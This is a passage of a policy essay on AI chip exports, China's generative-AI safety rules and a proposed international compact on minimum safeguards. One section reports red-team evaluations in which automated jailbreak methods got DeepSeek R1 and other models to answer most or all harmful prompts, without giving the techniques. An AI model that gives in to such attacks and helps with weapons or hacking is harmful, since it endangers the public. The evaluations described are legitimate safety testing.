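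McGuire doubts that China would spare many chips for foreign data centres when it has too few at home. That's a good reason to expect exports to be small, but not zero. The whole Egyptian order is about 0.13% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, so gaining a foothold in a new market would take few chips from buyers at home.

Small offers can still weaken the conditions that suppliers attach to chips. Egypt can now use each bid to seek better terms on the other, and American officials trying to beat Huawei may hesitate to add safeguards that Huawei does not require. Suppliers would be in a stronger bargaining position if they offered something Huawei can't, such as newer chips in large numbers, and attached the same modest conditions everywhere.

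### Could Beijing require safeguards itself?

A chip outside US-aligned supply is still under some government's authority. Most of the chips not covered by safeguard conditions are in China, including smuggled chips and those Nvidia sold lawfully. Chinese officials can inspect a data centre or order its owner to stop a training run, which no American supplier can do there.

The Chinese supply chain also has chokepoints, chiefly Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, that give Beijing leverage over developers, and chip scarcity adds to that leverage. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had been "allocated" about 16,000 Huawei chips, a word that suggests rationing. Beijing already attaches conditions to purchases of H200s and could add a safety test to the same approval process.

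China's existing rules address a different concern. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023) require companies that offer certain AI services to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out how to test a model. It lists 31 risks and requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Most of the risks concern politically forbidden content, discrimination, and violations of commercial or personal rights.

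These rules give China a working system for checking models before release, which many countries lack. For the rules to serve as minimum safeguards, the tests would have to examine in depth whether models give serious help with biological weapons and hacking. The rules would also have to extend to published weights, because the 2023 measures exempt developers who do not offer a service to the public in China.

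Official guidance has moved in that direction. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses the risks of AI spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and of people losing control of AI systems, but it isn't legally binding. China's proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools would have legal force, but they would restrict foreign buyers more than Chinese users.

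Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed AI safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024, promising to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, joined the international *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul that year. The Seoul signatories promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

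### How Chinese models do in misuse tests

Independent tests have found weak safeguards in leading Chinese models. In January 2025, researchers at the American networking company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, using an automated method of getting round refusals. *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that R1 blocked none of them. The method succeeded on 26% of prompts with OpenAI's o1-preview and 96% with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, so poor results were not limited to Chinese models.

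CAISI, the US testing centre, tested a newer version of R1 later that year. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also restricts China's access to chips, so readers might suspect bias. But CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also found weak safeguards when they jointly tested Kimi K3.

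These tests cover only three models from two Chinese companies, and Moonshot changed its approach with K3.1 Pro. Still, they show that Chinese rules had not produced strong protection against this kind of misuse. A Chinese company can pass a test of politically sensitive questions and still release a model that helps with an attack.

Beijing has reasons to close the gap. Criminals could use a Chinese model against Chinese banks or hospitals, and a pandemic that began abroad would spread to China. But open-weight models have won Chinese companies users around the world, and strict rules on publishing weights would threaten that success. China's armed forces and intelligence services would presumably also want versions without restrictions. Minimum safeguards against misuse by the public would still let a government keep such versions for itself, which makes the safeguards easier for both Beijing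 and Washington to accept.

### Proposals for shared minimum rules

Developers would have little reason to switch suppliers if chips from both sides carried the same basic conditions. The closest proposal to this is Britain's Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), adds beneficial use of AI to that list.

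UK Prime Minister Burnham's main worry is loss of control. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". But the compact's independent checks could also cover misuse, and a cloud company or chip seller could ask a customer for the results.

The proposal is still far from agreed. Britain is seeking international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Britain has presented itself as an honest broker. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico story, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies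 and a very tight timetable. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, rightly argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Without China, the compact would not cover the developers with the most compute free of safeguard conditions.

China has made its own proposals but has not publicly accepted the compact. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* that calls for shared safety standards and more access to AI for developing countries. China shares some common ground with Britain on testing and risk assessment. The harder disagreement is likely to be over chips, because Beijing could reasonably ask why it should accept common safeguards if Washington keeps refusing chips to companies that meet them.

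An agreement would not have to fully settle that dispute. Each government could apply the same misuse tests through the companies it controls. American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms would cover their customers, and Huawei and the Chinese clouds would cover theirs. Neither side would need to inspect the other's chips, but each would want proof that the other was running the tests honestly. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is a starting point, since outsiders can test any model whose weights are public. Beijing and Washington would have to give outside testers access to private models.
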